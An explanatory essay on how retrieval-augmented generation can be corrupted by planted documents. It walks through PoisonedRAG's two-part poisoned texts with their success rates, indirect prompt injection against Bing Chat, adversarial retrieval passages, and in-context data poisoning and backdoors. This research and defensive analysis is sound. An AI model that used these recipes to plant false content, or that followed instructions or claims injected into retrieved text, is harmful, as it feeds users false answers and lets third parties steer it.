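# Retrieved content as inference-time poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation

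## How retrieval-augmented generation works, and what poisoning and evasion mean

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question by first fetching relevant documents and placing them in a language model's prompt. Without retrieval, the model answers from its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The weights hold a lot of factual knowledge, but that knowledge stops at the date of the training data and rarely includes an organization's private files. A model that lacks a fact will also often invent one. Fetching documents when the question is asked eases all of these problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name, and *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists Bing Search, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity among the applications of RAG.

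The same arrangement means that anyone who gets text into the collection a RAG system searches may be able to change its answers, without access to the model. Research on this has grown quickly. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 studies of RAG security from the six years to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin by inserting malicious content before retrieval.

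### One question through the system

A RAG system searches a knowledge base, which may be a company's document store or an index of the web. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts the documents into short passages. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. They then ran each block through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding vector. Their vectors had 768 numbers each. Training adjusts the encoder so that a question and a passage that answers it get similar vectors.

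When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The retriever, the component that ranks documents, then scores passages by the dot product of the two vectors, meaning that it multiplies them number by number and adds up the results:

sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is a passage, and E_Q and E_P are the two encoders. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system can compute all 21 million passage vectors in advance and then encode only the question. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores, called the top-k, and the model receives only those.

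This toy example uses three made-up documents and made-up vectors of three numbers each. The question "When does Harwick library close on Fridays?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0.0).

| Document | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Harwick library shuts at six on Fridays." | (0.7, 0.6, 0.1) | 0.92 |
| B. "Harwick swimming pool closes at eight on Fridays." | (0.1, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.50 |
| C. "The county opened its first lending library in 1851." | (0.4, 0.1, 0.9) | 0.38 |

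For document A the sum is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.92. If k is 2, the model reads A and B and never sees C. Now suppose that somebody adds a document D, which gives the library's Friday closing time as nine, and that its vector is (0.8, 0.5, 0.1). D scores 0.94 and goes straight to the top, B drops out, and the model reads two closing times that contradict each other. D is a planted document, and it has to do two things to succeed: rank in the top-k, and get the model to repeat its answer. (Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.)

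The retriever's score measures how well a passage matches a question, not whether the passage is true, so a false statement on the right subject can score as high as a true one. Karpukhin and colleagues trained their encoders to score the relevant passage for each question above several irrelevant ones. This taught the retriever to match by meaning. It could connect a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings with a passage about the "villain" Sauron, which a keyword search would struggle to do. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the top 20 passages contained an answer 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the standard keyword method.

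In the last step the system joins the retrieved passages to the question and the model writes an answer. The 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues gave the passages to its generator, a model of 400 million parameters, one at a time and then took a weighted sum:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum runs over the top-k passages z. The first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage given question x, and the second is the probability that the generator produces answer y when given that passage, so a higher-ranked passage has more influence on the answer. In the simpler design Zou and colleagues describe, all k passages go into one prompt with the question and some standing instructions. This combined text is the model's context. Many systems also rerank the passages before assembling the prompt, a step Xu and colleagues include in their description of the pipeline.

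In 2020, Lewis and colleagues also tested whether changing the knowledge base would change their system's answers. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one, first with a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and then with a 2018 copy, keeping the weights the same. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 copy and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 copy. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders and 4% for the 2018 leaders. The experiment was meant to show that operators could easily update such a system without retraining it, and the paper lists as an advantage that its memory is "human-writable". Attackers depend on the same property. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and a larger one with more knowledge stored in its weights might not follow retrieved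 documents so closely.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt its output to examples or facts in its context. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, then a new English word, will usually continue with the French. The model's weights do not change, so the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

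The term "in-context learning" became common through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. On the TriviaQA set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the prompt or only recognizes a pattern it met in training. Textbooks have since adopted the word "learning" anyway. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats in-context learning as one way learning "can occur during inference", that is, while a trained model produces its answer.

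Retrieved documents mostly supply facts, whereas the GPT-3 experiments supplied worked examples, so the comparison with RAG is loose. But if a model really learns from its context, the documents in that context act somewhat like training data, and a false document is much like poisoned training data.

### Poisoning and evasion

The terms "poisoning" and "evasion" predate chatbots and are usually distinguished by the stage at which the attacker acts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction. In training-data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters examples that a model will learn from, which makes the trained model misbehave. In evasion, the attacker crafts an input that an already trained model gets wrong.

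*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains the difference between evasion and poisoning with the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot use evasion because it cannot edit the competitor's messages. But the filter learns from the mail that people receive, so the retailer can poison it by sending carefully chosen messages to people inside an organization.

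Poisoning attacks differ in how much of the model's behavior they aim to change. An availability attack aims to make the whole model useless. Vassilev and colleagues cite an early case from 2008, in which Nelson and co-workers fed a spam filter junk messages padded with many words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more and more legitimate messages. An operator who monitors a filter's accuracy will usually notice such an attack.

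Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the result for one chosen input and leaves the rest alone. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a network that distinguished pictures of dogs from pictures of fish. To make the network misclassify one particular fish, they slightly altered a picture of a dog so that people still saw a dog, but the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the fish. They added this picture, correctly labeled as a dog, to about 1,800 training images. After training, the network classified the fish as a dog. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, while accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. It always worked partly because only the network's last layer was being retrained, and that layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it was bound to fit the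 poisoned image. When the researchers retrained all the layers of a different network, they needed around 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only in the presence of a trigger. In the standard example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a road-sign detector on ordinary photographs plus copies of stop-sign photographs with a yellow square added to the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". The detector's average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. With the square added, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

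Vassilev and colleagues describe an evasion attack on stop signs, in which researchers put black and white stickers on the signs and fooled a classifier that nobody had tampered with. Gu and colleagues explain how this kind of attack differs from their own poisoning attack. To fool a network that hasn't been tampered with, an attacker has to find a pattern that happens to exploit a weakness, whereas an attacker who has poisoned the training can choose any sticker. Both attacks require someone to put a sticker on the sign.

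### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

By early 2023, when companies began connecting chatbots to search engines, users had already found that they could override a chatbot's instructions by typing their own, a trick known as prompt injection. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how someone other than the user could be the attacker. A chatbot that reads web pages or email on a user's behalf also reads any instructions that a third party has left there, and it may follow them. They named this indirect prompt injection.

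They demonstrated it on Bing Chat (then running on GPT-4), the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, and test applications they had built. Hidden text in a web page could make Bing Chat give false summaries or try to persuade the user to reveal a name, and in most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but did not block them when they were in a web page. One test application, which could save notes between sessions, stored part of the attacker's text. It behaved normally after a reset, but came under the attacker's control again when it reread its notes.

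These demonstrations did not measure success rates, and they tested what injected text does once it reaches the model, not whether a search would retrieve it. For Bing Chat, the researchers put their text in a page that was already open in the browser, partly to avoid leaving live attacks on the public web. The text therefore did not have to outrank other pages in a search. The results on Copilot were weaker, and the injections were much less effective inside larger programs. Greshake and colleagues' argument that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions has nevertheless lasted. Two years later, Vassilev and colleagues still attributed many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for the two.

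A planted document can mislead a model with a false statement alone, without containing any instructions. Zou and colleagues use the question of who heads OpenAI as their running example, and their planted text states that it is Tim Cook. Retrieved text is meant to supply the model with facts, and a filter that looks for commands would not catch a false one.

### Planted in advance, read at the time of use

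So is planting a false document a case of poisoning or of evasion? There is a decent argument for each.

The attacker is in the same position as a poisoner. Like the retailer with the spam filter, the attacker cannot change the input, which here is a question typed by a stranger, but can add something to a large body of data beforehand and wait. The data may even come from the same places as training data. Shafahi and colleagues noted that an attacker could leave poisoned images on the web for a data-collecting program to pick up, and an attacker could leave a false page for a search index in the same way.

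For the model, the attack works like evasion. Nobody tampered with its training, which ended long before the attack, and the attack does not change its weights. The model answers wrongly because the planted document is in its input, and without that document it would answer as before.

Older systems such as spam filters and sign detectors kept only their training data for later use, so there was little need to distinguish planting data in advance from changing the model's weights. A RAG system has a second store of data, which it consults for every answer but never trains on, so an attacker can plant data there without changing the weights.

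Researchers' terminology reflects the difficulty. Zou and colleagues put "poisoned" in their attack's name but state that it poisons no training data. Greshake and colleagues considered their injections conceptually similar to backdoors, although they altered no model. Xu and colleagues classify planted documents as "knowledge poisoning" and put Greshake's attack in a separate category, for attacks that exploit the context after retrieval.

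The choice between "poisoning" and "evasion" matters because defenders tend to borrow methods from whichever literature they think applies. Against poisoning, they clean the data before use, or train several models on separate portions of it and take a vote. Defenses against evasion include training the model on hostile inputs and checking that small changes to an input don't change the output. Which of these methods still work when the bad data is in a knowledge base depends on how closely the attack resembles each one, and ten cases test that resemblance in different ways. The first concerns in-context learning, and whether a model that reads examples in its prompt does anything similar to training on them.

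## Transformers that learn from examples in the prompt

One explanation of in-context learning is that the model runs a learning algorithm as it processes the prompt, using the examples in the prompt as training data. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) works out a simple case in which processing the examples and training on them are exactly the same calculation.

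### One step of gradient descent

The case is linear regression, which predicts a number y from a list of numbers x by computing w · x. The list of weights w is what the learner has to find. For n examples, a common measure of error is half the average squared mistake:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (w · x_i − y_i)²

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the error fastest, then repeats. Here one step changes w by the following amount, where η is the learning rate (the size of the step):

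Δw = −(η/n) Σ (w · x_i − y_i) x_i

If the weights start at zero, the term w · x_i disappears and the weights after one step are (η/n) Σ y_i x_i. The prediction for a new input x_q, the query, is the dot product of those weights with x_q:

prediction = (η/n) Σ y_i (x_i · x_q)

This last line no longer contains the weights. To compute it, you take the dot product of the query and each example, multiply it by that example's answer, and add up the results.

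Attention computes a very similar sum. It is the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. An attention layer computes three vectors for each token (a word or piece of a word): a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the context, and uses the results to set how much of each value to add. Von Oswald and colleagues chose a layer's weights so that the queries and keys pick out the x part of each example, the values pick out the y part (with a minus sign, which a final step reverses), and the total is scaled by η/n. They also left out standard attention's softmax, a function that turns the dot products into positive weights adding up to one. This version, known as linear attention, computes exactly the sum above.

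This construction proves only that a transformer could learn by gradient descent. To test whether training produces one that does, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of regression problems, each with ten examples. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost perfectly matched those of one gradient descent step, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones they had designed by hand. The agreement held when they changed the range of the inputs. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. The match was looser when they restored softmax. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, since they had used small networks and simple problems.

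### What one planted example does

In this example, the inputs are single numbers, the learning rate is 1, and the four clean examples all have x = 1 and y = 2. The query is x = 1. The table shows what the formula predicts when an attacker adds examples to these four.

| Added to the four clean examples | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 / 4 | 2 |
| One pair (1, −18) | (8 − 18) / 5 | −2 |
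| One pair (0.5, −18) | (8 − 9) / 5 | −0.2 |
| One pair (0, −18) | (8 − 0) / 5 | 1.6 |
| Five pairs (1, −2) | (8 − 10) / 9 | −0.22 |

In the second row, the prediction is the same whether a model trains on the planted pair or only reads it. A one-weight model trained on the five pairs, starting from zero, has w = −2 after the first step, so it predicts −2 at x = 1. A linear attention layer with the five pairs in its context also outputs −2, and none of its weights change.

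The planted pair's effect on the answer is its similarity to the query times its value. A pair half as similar has half the effect, and a pair with no similarity only dilutes the clean examples. So the attacker has to guess roughly what the query will be. A retriever's dot-product score works similarly, but the retriever discards everything outside the top-k, while this layer adds up every example it is given.

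The attack depends heavily on an extreme value. As the last row shows, an attacker limited to ordinary values such as −2 needs five planted pairs to outweigh four clean ones. Planted text in a RAG system is usually closer to this case than to the pair with −18, because a false statement, such as a wrong closing time for a library, can look much like a true one.

### Attacks on in-context regression

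*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the second row. If a one-layer linear transformer has learned to do regression in context, an attacker can make it produce any output by replacing one example in the prompt. This works even if the attacker draws x from the same distribution as the clean examples and chooses only y, or fixes y and chooses only x. In the toy example, the y that moves the prediction to −2 is 5 × (−2) − 8 = −18.

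They attribute the weakness to the algorithm the transformer has learned, a single gradient step, which cannot detect and discard outliers. Ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line to data, has a similar problem, and an attack that corrupts its data would be called poisoning rather than evasion. The analogy with training-data poisoning is therefore about as close as it could be in this setting.

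Anwar and colleagues then attacked transformers built like GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They had trained these transformers from scratch on regression problems with 40 examples and 20 numbers per input. They used the network's gradients to search for attacks, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and three training runs. Changing the x of a single example brought the output very close to the attacker's target. Attacks that changed only y values generally had to alter several examples. Adding layers did not consistently protect the model. Longer prompts helped if the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but made almost no difference if the attacker could alter a fixed share of them.

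Adversarial training, the defense against evasion in which a model trains on hostile inputs, helped. Networks trained against three altered examples also resisted seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training after 500,000 ordinary steps worked about as well as adversarial training throughout. Training against altered y values moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against altered x values reduced it very little. Anwar and colleagues found this surprising, because regression that withstands an attacker is a hard problem in statistics, but they warned against reading too much into results on such a simple task.

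In later theoretical work, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) extends the case for adversarial training to data drawn from Gaussian clusters, and *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that provable robustness grows with a model's capacity, which is in tension with the finding that extra layers did not help.

### Attacks on language models

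He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, attacked real language models on real text. In their setup, a user keeps a pool of labeled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and the system draws five at random for each prompt. The attacker wants to make the model worse at the whole task and can edit part of the pool, but doesn't know which model the user has, what the questions will be or how the prompt is laid out.

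The attacker leaves every label correct and changes at most five words, characters or tokens in each example. To choose the changes, the attacker runs the examples through a freely available model and looks at its hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes. Earlier research had found that these states encode the task the model infers from the examples. The attack searches for edits that move the states in all layers at once as far as possible from their original values.

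The figures below are for the film reviews, after He and colleagues had altered the whole pool.

| Model | Clean examples | Random labels | Synonyms swapped | Tokens added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 88.6% | 82.1% | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 76.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 92.5% | 81.5% | 82.3% |

Random guessing would score about 50%, so at 18.5% the attacked Llama model must often have given the opposite label or something that wasn't a label. The two GPT models were much less affected, but the attacker had prepared the edits on Llama2-7B, not on them. All of these models are now several generations old.

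Llama's accuracy fell by a little over 7 percentage points when a tenth of the pool was altered, and by 15 when a fifth was. With a tenth altered, about 41% of random draws of five contain at least one altered example (1 − 0.9⁵). If one altered example did as much harm as five, accuracy would have fallen by nearly 30 points. A clean majority in the prompt therefore seems to offer protection. Random selection keeps the majority clean, but a retriever does not select at random, so someone who knows how to rank highly for a question may be able to fill several of the top places.

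He and colleagues tried two defenses simpler than robust training, which they did not test. The first was to look for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it worked better against added tokens than against synonyms. The second was to have GPT-4 paraphrase the examples. This brought Llama's accuracy back to 80.2% after the added-token attack but only to 52.1% after the synonym attack, because a paraphrase tends to keep the meaning of the original words.

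*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, classifies this attack as poisoning but notes that it happens at inference and does not modify the weights. The survey also describes ICLAttack, a backdoor version in which examples in the prompt teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger without fine-tuning. Classifying these attacks as poisoning makes sense if the examples serve as training data, which is still disputed.

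### Recognizing a task instead of learning it

The main rival to the gradient-descent account is an older one from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* proposed that a model uses the examples to identify which of the tasks it learned in training the prompt calls for. In one illustration, a prompt gives Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then leaves Marie Curie's nationality blank. The model was trained on many short biographies, which tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. It recognizes the pattern and supplies "Polish", which it had also learned in training.

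Formally, the model averages over hidden "concepts", each of which is a way of generating text:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

(The paper uses an integral because the concepts may form a continuous range.) The formula has the same form as the one Lewis and colleagues used to combine retrieved passages, with concepts in place of passages. The second factor follows Bayes' rule. Each example multiplies the odds of one concept over another by the ratio of the probabilities they give that example. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the right concept outweighs the others and the predictions become as good as possible. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes with unseen states), that the model has learned this mixture perfectly, and that the mixture includes the right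 concept, which is distinct enough from the others. Small transformers they trained on artificial text of this kind learned in context.

On this account, a planted example can only steer the model toward a task it can already do, whereas under gradient descent one extreme example can produce any output. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it should label reviews normally rather than in reverse, and each planted example is four times as likely under the reversed task. One planted example cuts the odds to 9 to 4, and a second cuts them to 9 to 16, making the reversed task more likely. The number of examples the attacker needs depends on the starting odds, and at 99 to 1 it would have been four.

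The random-label results in He and colleagues' table fit the Bayesian account fairly well. A learner that fitted a rule to those labels from scratch would have had nothing to learn from, yet Llama2-7B lost only 6.5 points, presumably because the reviews themselves showed what the task was. Xie and colleagues had shown in theory that the inputs carry such information. On Twitter messages classified by emotion, however, random labels cut the same model's score from 73.1% to 43.6%, so it was using the labels there. I suspect the model both infers the task from the inputs and learns from the labels, in proportions that depend on how familiar the task is.

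Real language models approximate Bayesian updating only roughly, at best. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language, though small transformers come close to the exact Bayesian answer on controlled tasks. Under Bayes' rule, a model's predictions should not drift, on average, as it processes text sampled from its own predictions. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models violated this condition on several toy tasks. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context.

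### Do real language models learn by gradient descent?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, also question whether the gradient-descent account applies to real language models. They object that the supporting experiments used networks trained specifically to learn from examples in the prompt, whereas a language model trains on ordinary text and picks up the ability along the way. These experiments therefore don't establish that language models use gradient descent, even though they show that a transformer can.

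Shen and colleagues also compared the theory with LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that model's size, von Oswald and colleagues' construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in certain weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Example order is another difficulty, because the sum in the toy calculation is the same in any order, while shuffling the examples often changes a language model's answers. Shen and colleagues also gave LLaMA up to eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned copies of it on the same examples, and compared the words that each version considered most likely. Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less than two prompts with the examples in different orders.

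They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an "open hypothesis", which seems right. They tested the strong claim that it holds for any pretrained model and any well-defined task, and they could not search every part of the network for a smaller model inside it that might be learning by gradient descent.

Even on regression, the evidence for plain gradient descent has weakened. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers use a faster method that accounts for the error's curvature as well as its slope. Anwar and colleagues used their attacks to test whether a GPT-2-style network takes one gradient step, in which case an attack calculated for that step should work on it. The attacks made the network's answers much worse but did not move them to the attacker's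 target. Attacks often failed to transfer even between two large networks that differed only in their random starting weights. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) still describes the theory as unsettled, including for the simple functions on which in-context learning is known to succeed.

The formula is therefore of little use to an attacker trying to hit a precise target in a real model. The attack by He and colleagues needed no such formula, and it worked to some degree on every model they tried.

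### Any context as a change of weights

The theories so far concern prompts made of examples. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something that covers any prompt, including one that contains a retrieved document. In a transformer, the output of an attention layer goes into a small ordinary network whose first step is to multiply it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. Then removing the context and adding the following to W leaves the result unchanged:

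ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Single numbers can be used to check this. If W = 3, a = 2 and the context adds δ = 2, the layer computes 3 × (2 + 2) = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 3, so without the context the updated layer computes (3 + 3) × 2, which is also 12. Dherin and colleagues confirmed the full version on a ten-layer transformer, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. They also note that other researchers have changed individual facts in language models by editing the weights with matrices of the same form.

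The result shows only that a false document in the context has the same effect as a change to the model's weights. The computer never makes that change, and the change is different for each token. If a is 1 instead of 2 and the context again adds 2, ΔW has to be 6. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to the designs used in the Llama and Gemma models, where the updates also have to be recomputed at every step.

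The algebra is also too general to show whether a planted document is more like poisoning or evasion. Any change to a layer's input can be rewritten as a change to its weights, so even an evasion attack, such as putting stickers on a road sign to fool an untampered classifier, would count as a weight change. Dherin and colleagues concede that writing their updates as gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra. Their better evidence is an experiment on linear regression, in which the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning on the same examples.

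They also tried to replace a context with one fixed change to the weights that would work for every query. This worked approximately for a single-layer network doing regression. If it worked for large models, someone could turn a planted document into a lasting edit of the weights, and retrieval poisoning would be much less distinct from training-data poisoning.

### From examples to statements

Some RAG systems retrieve labeled examples, and He and colleagues mention an attacker who tampers with reviews of one brand in such a system. Those examples are directly comparable to training data. But a page that gives a library's closing time contains no pairs of inputs and answers from which to infer a rule, and the model can answer the question by copying the time from the page. How readily it copies depends partly on what it learned about the subject in training, and experiments that use regression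 on made-up numbers cannot measure that effect.

The effect also lasts only as long as the pair (1, −18) stays in the prompt. Without it, the attention layer predicts 2 for the next query. The model that trained on the pair keeps its weight of −2 until someone retrains it without the pair. A planted document falls between these two cases, because the retriever can put it back into the context for every later question it matches.

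## The two conditions a planted document must meet in PoisonedRAG

A planted document can influence an answer only if the retriever selects it, often from millions of others. PoisonedRAG, posted in 2024 and published at USENIX Security in 2025, describes how an attacker who knows very little about the system could get a document selected and get the model to repeat its claim. Zou and colleagues call this kind of attack knowledge corruption. The attacker chooses both the question and the false answer in advance.

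### The attacker's problem

In the paper's running example, the target question is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook". The attacker can add a few documents per question to the knowledge base, for instance by editing Wikipedia or publishing a web page, but cannot read the documents already there, see the language model's weights or send the model a question. The attacker also knows nothing about the retriever in the black-box version, but has its weights in the white-box version. Having the weights is realistic when a system uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

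Zou and colleagues write the task as an optimization problem:

maximize over Γ: (1/M) Σ 1[LLM(Q_i, E_i) = R_i]

subject to: E_i = Retrieve(Q_i, D ∪ Γ)

Here D is the existing knowledge base, Γ is the set of planted documents and M is the number of target questions. For each question Q_i, R_i is the attacker's answer and E_i is the set of top-k documents the retriever returns. The bracket is 1 if the model gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the first line is the attack success rate.

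The planted documents affect the model's answer only through E_i, which the second line defines. The retrieval condition is therefore that a planted document must reach the top-k. The first line gives the generation condition, that the model must answer R_i after reading E_i. The attacker cannot test this directly without knowing which other documents will be in E_i. Zou and colleagues instead test whether a model gives the false answer when the planted document is its only context. They expect a document that works alone to be more likely to work alongside others.

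PoisonedRAG describes both conditions as necessary. The retrieval condition is strictly necessary, but the generation condition in its simplified form is not, since several documents might together persuade a model that none of them would persuade alone. Still, a planted document that doesn't affect the model's answer is useless, however highly it ranks.

Neither condition is enough alone. A copy of the question would rank very highly but contain no answer, while a convincing false paragraph might be worded so differently from the question that the system fails to retrieve it. Even a document that meets both conditions can fail if a clean document in the top-k gives the right answer. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about who wrote the carol "What Child Is This?" when it was given both a planted text and a clean one.

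### A text in two parts

PoisonedRAG meets each condition with a separate piece of text and joins the two as P = S ⊕ I. S makes the combined text match the question, and I contains the false claim.

To produce I, the attacker has a language model write about 30 words supporting the false answer, then checks whether a model gives that answer when those words are its only context. If it doesn't, the attacker tries again. GPT-4 needed between one and three attempts on average, depending on the dataset. In the passage for the OpenAI question, Cook leaves Apple to run OpenAI in 2024.

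In the black-box version, S is simply the target question. A question is very similar to itself under almost any retriever, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the system uses, and the question does not contradict the claim that follows it. (It does give filters something to look for.)

In the white-box version, the attacker starts from the question and replaces its words to solve this problem:

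S = argmax Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I))

The functions f_Q and f_T are the retriever's encoders for questions and documents, and the search runs over candidate texts S′. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG uses HotFlip, a method that uses a network's gradients to estimate which word substitutions will raise the score most. The result is a string of half-related words followed by a fluent false statement. This step, which gets the poison into the context, is an evasion attack on the retriever because it crafts an input that an already trained network scores too highly.

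### What the experiments found

Zou and colleagues used three sets of questions, each with its own knowledge base. Natural Questions had 2,681,468 texts, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, had 5,233,329. MS-MARCO, which draws on Bing search results, had 8,841,823. From each set they took 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The retriever, Contriever, passed the top five texts to Google's PaLM 2. Without an attack, the system answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

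The black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. On Natural Questions, it succeeded at least 88% of the time with each of eight language models, including GPT-4, though all eight are now old.

Knowing the retriever's weights barely helped the attack. The white-box version scored 97%, 94% and 90%, although slightly more of its texts reached the top five. The researchers suggest that HotFlip's substitutions sometimes disrupt the meaning of the text, and that the plain question at the start may help the text influence the model's answer as well as get retrieved.

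These figures count an attack as successful if the model's answer contains the attacker's answer. When the researchers judged the answers by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In one case, the planted text had set its claim in "an alternate universe", and GPT-4 repeated that detail before giving the true answer.

The next table shows the results of planting only one part of the text or using a different attack. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate, and the figure in brackets is the share of planted texts that reached the top five.

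| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3% (100%) | 6% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| False claim only | 69% (48%) | 100% (99%) | 57% (36%) |
| Question and claim | 97% (96%) | 99% (100%) | 91% (89%) |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 62% (73%) | 93% (99%) | 71% (75%) |
| Text tuned to steer a language model | 2% (0%) | 1% (0%) | 2% (0%) |
| Text tuned to be retrieved for any question | 1% (99%) | 1% (100%) | 3% (97%) |

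The question alone nearly always reached the model but almost never changed its answer. The claim alone often changed the answer when the retriever returned it. On HotpotQA, the retriever found the claim even without the question attached, presumably because the claim already named the people and places in the question. The fifth row is weaker evidence because the researchers tuned that text on a different model, Vicuna-7B, and the retriever never returned it. The test therefore doesn't show whether the text would have worked on PaLM 2.

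PoisonedRAG was less effective against more elaborate systems. Its success rate on Natural Questions fell to 77% with Self-RAG and 78% with CRAG, two designs that assess retrieved text before relying on it. An agent that ran its own searches in several steps gave the attacker's answer to 72% of the target questions from Natural Questions and 52% of those from MS-MARCO.

Like targeted training-data poisoning, the attack had little effect on questions the attacker had not targeted. In the black-box test, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 such questions, and none of the answers changed.

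### Passages that rank highly but carry no answer

The last row of the table is an earlier attack. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted a few passages to appear in the results for as many questions as possible, including questions the attacker had never seen. They searched for the passage a with the highest average score over a set of sample questions:

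a = argmax (1/|Q|) Σ E_q(q) · E_p(a′)

This objective optimizes only for retrieval, not for what a reader or a language model will conclude from the passage. The search, which also used HotFlip, turned ordinary passages into mostly meaningless strings of 50 tokens.

One such passage reached Contriever's top 20 for 84.2% of unseen Natural Questions queries. The attack was much less effective against the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, succeeding on 0% of queries with one passage and 18.8% with fifty. With 500 passages, it worked on at least half the queries for every retriever in the main comparison. Fifty passages tuned on Natural Questions also reached Contriever's top 20 for 94.1% of questions about finance. Passages tuned for one retriever rarely worked on another, and none worked on BM25, the standard formula for keyword search.

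When Zou and colleagues put passages of this kind into a RAG system, 99% of them reached the top five results on Natural Questions, but the attack succeeded only 1% of the time because the passages gave the model nothing to repeat.

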